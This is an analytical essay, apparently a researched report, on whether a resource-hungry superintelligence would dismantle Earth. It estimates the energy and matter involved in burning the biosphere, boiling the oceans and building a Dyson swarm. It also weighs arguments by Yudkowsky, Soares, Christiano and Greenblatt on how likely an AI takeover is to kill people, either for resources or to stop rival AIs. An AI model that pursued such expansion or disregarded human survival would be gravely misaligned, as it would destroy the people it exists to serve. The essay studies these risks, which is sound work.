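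Earth's interior would be the last part of the rocky planets to dismantle if the order were set by energy per kilogram, because it takes the most. Venus takes about 32 megajoules per kilogram, slightly less than Earth, and has 82% of Earth's mass. Venus, Mars, Mercury, the Moon and the asteroid belt together provide 5.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms, about twice what a complete swarm needs at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. A builder who wanted to finish sooner might still dismantle Earth at the same time as the others, because the heat limit applies to each body separately. If the Moon and the four rocky planets were all at the same temperature and their launchers were equally efficient, leaving Earth intact would reduce the combined rate of removal by about a sixth.

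## Would the atoms in human bodies and habitats be wanted?

A builder would give up about half of the rocky matter in the inner Solar System if it left Earth intact, but almost none if it spared only people and the things they have made. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that all human bodies together weigh 430 million tonnes, an average of 54 kilograms each. Everything people have made weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, according to *The potential of CO2-based production cycles in biotechnology*, and most of it is construction material such as concrete and gravel.

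| What the AI would leave alone | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 4.3 × 10¹¹ kg | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of Earth's mass |
| Everything people have made | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of Earth's mass |
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Humanity's energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |

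An AI that wanted as much computing as possible would take even the smallest of these shares if it gained more computing than it lost by doing so. The gain depends on which resource limits its computer.

### What the remark about atoms assumes

Yudkowsky (2008) made the remark about atoms in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter supposes that an AI has molecular nanotechnology, machines that can rearrange matter atom by atom. Such an AI could remake all the matter in the Solar System to suit its goal, which would kill people unless the goal took account of them. For this argument to work, the AI must have a use for all the matter within reach, but human bodies don't have to be especially useful.

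*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a similar view of the distant future. It argues that the only long-run constraints on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, are the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares now give a broader list of motives. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that an AI could use matter and energy to build more hardware, cool its processors and launch probes to collect more resources.

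### If matter runs short

When matter is the limit, every extra kilogram adds some computing. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, hardware with the mass of an average human body would support 1.35 kilowatts of computing, a little more than one of Nvidia's B200 chips uses. Hardware with the mass of all human bodies would support 11 terawatts. A complete Dyson swarm would have seven trillion times that much computing power.

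Bodies would also be a poor raw material. They are over 90% oxygen, carbon and hydrogen by mass and contain almost no silicon. Carbon might be worth having, but the continental crust holds 700 million times as much of it as people do.

Rock would be an easy substitute for the atoms in human bodies. People already extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, which matches the mass of all human bodies every day and a half. An AI dismantling Earth as fast as it could radiate the heat from a 1,000 K surface would remove that much in a tenth of a second. Human bodies make up only about 10⁻¹³ of the planet's mass, and the AI would have taken the ground, air and water people depend on long before it needed that last fraction. A shortage of matter would therefore endanger people mainly by leading the AI to dismantle the planet they live on.

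Human bodies would be worth far more to an AI that could turn any matter entirely into energy. Together, their 430 million tonnes would yield 3.9 × 10²⁸ joules, as much as Earth receives from sunlight in 7,000 years. But any other matter of the same mass would yield as much, and the Sun emits that much energy in 100 seconds.

If hardware took a lot of power to maintain, extra matter would be less valuable. Once a computer had the best amount of hardware for its power supply, adding another kilogram would slow it down, whether that kilogram came from a body or a rock. This wouldn't make people safe, because the AI would still benefit from more sunlight and fuel.

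### If power runs short

An AI short of power could burn living things. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that this would give it a faster start, so its probes could reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of range. He says, from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to that area in a day.

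Soares' figure is about eight times too high for the planet as a whole. Resilience's *The Earth's Battery Is Running Low* gives 35 × 10²¹ joules as the chemical energy in living things when they contained 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. They now contain 550 billion tonnes. At the same ratio, that is 1.9 × 10²² joules, or 31 hours of the sunlight reaching Earth. But most of that energy is in land plants, and only about half the sunlight reaches the ground. So the plants on an average square metre of land hold nearly seven days' worth of the sunlight that reaches it, which is close to Soares' figure.

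Tree trunks and other plant stems hold over half the carbon in living things, according to *The Woody Planet*, while all animals, including people, hold less than 0.4%. All human bodies together contain roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ joules of chemical energy, as much as Earth receives from the Sun in 12 seconds. An AI burning the biosphere for fuel would want the forests, and people would starve if it burned those and the crops.

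The biosphere would be worth much more to an AI at the start of its expansion than later. It holds 1.9 × 10²² joules, which could meet humanity's present energy use for about 30 years but would run a 10¹⁷-watt computer for only two days. The Sun emits that much energy in 50 microseconds.

Soares argues that the AI could harvest both the biosphere and the Sun, and that burning the biosphere would be worthwhile whenever it yielded more energy than it used. This is right once the AI has machines to spare. While machines are scarce, though, each one that cuts down trees could be building solar collectors or more machines instead. Harvesting the biosphere would have to give a better return than those other jobs, and it is unclear whether it would.

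Solar power would also compete with people for land. Panels that convert a fifth of the light reaching the ground supply an average of about 37 watts per square metre. Covering an area equal to all the world's cropland with these panels would supply about 600 terawatts, 30 times humanity's energy use, and warm the planet by less than a degree. If the AI built on farmland, people could starve long before Earth overheated. It could use deserts and oceans first, but it would have no reason to prefer them unless building there took fewer resources or it wanted to avoid harming people.

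### If cooling runs short

Fusion would take little land but release a lot of heat. I'd Rather Be Writing describes the book's scenario, in which people die because an AI called Sable builds ever more fusion plants, until Earth is too hot for humans but not for factories. The physics is plausible, because chips can work at temperatures that would kill people.

By Balbi and Lingam's formula, an AI that let Earth's surface reach 350 K (77 °C) could release 1.4 × 10¹⁷ watts of new heat, 14 times as much as if it stopped at 6 °C of warming. This would make Earth too hot for humans, whether or not the AI wanted the atoms in their bodies.

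The AI could avoid this by putting the hardware in space. Lifting it would take little energy compared with what the machine would use over years of running, but building the launchers and the factories in space might delay the AI.

### Boiling the oceans

Water could absorb heat faster than Earth's surface can radiate it. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI would start on a planet with "vast oceans waiting to be heated up and boiled off as coolant".

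The oceans weigh about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, and boiling them away would take 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. They could therefore absorb the heat of a 10¹⁹-watt computer for almost 12 years. Such a computer would use about 60 times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. Fissioning all the uranium in known deposits could warm the oceans by only about 0.1 °C, but fusing the deuterium in seawater could release enough energy to boil them away more than 4,000 times.

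Boiling the oceans would work as a coolant only once. The steam would form a thick atmosphere that let only about 300 watts per square metre escape to space until the surface was hot enough to glow, so the planet would be harder to cool than before. The benefit is also small compared with a swarm, because the Sun emits 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules in ten seconds. Boiling the oceans would make sense only as a way to build the swarm sooner.

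In an online exchange about the idea, one participant guessed that it would save very little time compared with going straight to space, probably several days and perhaps a few months. That estimate depends on how fast industry could grow in space. The participant also expected the AI to give human preferences some weight, and rival powers to have made peace before any of them could boil an ocean.

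### Would a Dyson swarm freeze Earth?

Soares argues that the biosphere would freeze if an AI wrapped the Sun in a Dyson sphere, but this depends on where the energy goes. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, a Dyson sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless it sends some out of the system in another form, such as radio waves. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as many watts as it does now, but as infrared instead of visible light. The planet might settle near 278 K (5 °C), the temperature of a bare ball that absorbs all the power reaching Earth. Plants would still die because they can't use that infrared for photosynthesis, and people would run out of food.

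Earth would freeze if the AI sent the energy far away. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes collectors close to a star that beam power to factories elsewhere, perhaps by laser. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention taking matter out of the Sun and fusing it in power plants. If no light or infrared reached Earth, the air over land would at first cool by about 2 °C a day, though the oceans would take centuries to freeze through.

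A complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block the planet's sunlight, but Peters calculated that its infrared radiation would heat the planet by 140 °C.

### What a gap for sunlight would cost

An AI could leave a gap in the swarm so that sunlight still reached Earth. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts the cost at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's income, because that is the share of the Sun's light that Earth receives. (If Anyone Builds It correctly gives this as one part in 2.2 billion, but its percentage for the same share is 100 times too high.)

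A real gap would probably let out more light than Earth receives, because the Sun is much wider than Earth. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. It would let out 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, 30,000 times as much as reaches Earth, although collectors farther out could catch most of the light that misses Earth.

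The gap would also have to follow Earth, but collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth. Each collector could turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun. If the AI instead kept a band of the swarm empty all the way around the Sun, it would lose 0.7% of the light.

A gap in the swarm wouldn't be enough by itself to spare Earth. Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap, plus up to as much power again in infrared from the rest of the swarm. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, this could raise the average surface temperature to about 86 °C. To spare Earth, the AI would have to give up a little sunlight and also, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, aim the infrared away from Earth, which would take deliberate design and maintenance.

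### Does the size of space protect people?

Some people who favour rapid AI development argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault having $170 billion doesn't mean he will give a stranger $77, which is the same share of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that you could easily keep 41 stones in your house, but you probably don't.

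This is a good reply to the argument from size. However much light there is elsewhere, a watt of the light heading for Earth could erase as many bits as any other watt. An AI would lose little by sparing Earth because light is so abundant, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so. Yudkowsky uses the analogy only to refute the claim about size, and it doesn't show that an AI would have no reason to spare Earth. He accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so with 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. That would cover only the energy in their food. Growing the food and keeping people warm would take far more, but even humanity's total energy use is a tiny share of the Sun's output.

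People might not be able to pay for their sunlight by trading with an AI. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky objects that Ricardo's law only compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show that trading is more profitable than taking the other side's land. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. People would be in the same position if an AI could produce more with their sunlight than they could.

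Yudkowsky's argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight instead of a few gigawatts. He argues that companies would treat an AI content with one solar panel as a failure and build a more ambitious one. An AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that more energy could always serve a little better. An AI that wants all the sunlight seems likely to appear if many developers keep building AIs and nobody restrains the most ambitious ones, but it is much less certain that any single AI would want that much.

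### How much would sparing Earth slow an AI down?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in a comment on the essay, guessing that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of the gain would come from speed, since developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month.

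A rough calculation supports his range. Suppose an AI limits itself to 10¹⁶ watts on Earth, although it could use 10¹⁹ watts for a decade if it boiled the oceans. In the worst case, it starts building in space with a thousandth of the industry it would otherwise have had. If that industry keeps doubling, it needs ten more doublings to catch up.

Delay costs resources because the universe's expansion is accelerating. A probe leaving now at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away. That distance shrinks by about one light year each year, so the volume within reach shrinks by

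3 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

| Time for industry in space to double | Delay from ten extra doublings | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan) | 6.7 years | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 day | 10 days | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

The faster machines can copy themselves, the less an AI would gain by ruining Earth. The real delay could be shorter than in the table, because the AI could begin building in space before its industry on Earth reached the limit.

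Even these small shares represent enormous amounts. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a year's delay would lose three or four of them. Soares emphasizes the number of galaxies and Christiano the share. Both descriptions are correct, but an AI that cared only about resources would still want those galaxies. A gap in the swarm would lose far less, since even the 0.7% band would lose only part of one star's light.

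### How much regard for people would be enough?

Christiano concludes that even a slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain in resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that to protect the environment and on many other causes. Soares answers that the essay was only about an AI with no regard for people. The two therefore agree on much of what such an AI would do, but Christiano thinks complete indifference is less likely than Soares does.

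Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, reaches conclusions similar to Christiano's. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its resources. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people at about 85%. The motive could come from its own preferences or from a deal with aliens or other powers that cared about people. He sees about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, made mistakes or was racing against rivals.

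In a race, even a short delay could greatly reduce a competitor's share of resources. If two rival industries each double every week and one falls a week behind, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. *On Eating the Sun* suggests that AIs acting together might avoid decisions that are hard to reverse, but still predicts that they would use up the Sun.

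An AI that cared slightly about people might still not preserve Earth. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Soares thinks an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it to build improved versions instead of keeping the originals.

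An AI might also care about people in a way that gave it no reason to spare those already alive. In a LessWrong discussion, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, one participant agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep people alive, since it would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. The participant adds that human motives often aren't like this. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, which is roughly the choice an AI would face if sparing Earth delayed it by a few months.

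An AI might also have reasons to kill people besides wanting resources. Soares argues that it might do so to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Christiano replies that a very powerful AI could guard against a rival with much less than a trillionth of its resources, though a weaker one might find killing people easier. Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15% and attributes the rest to the takeover itself or to AIs that wanted people dead. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction much more likely.
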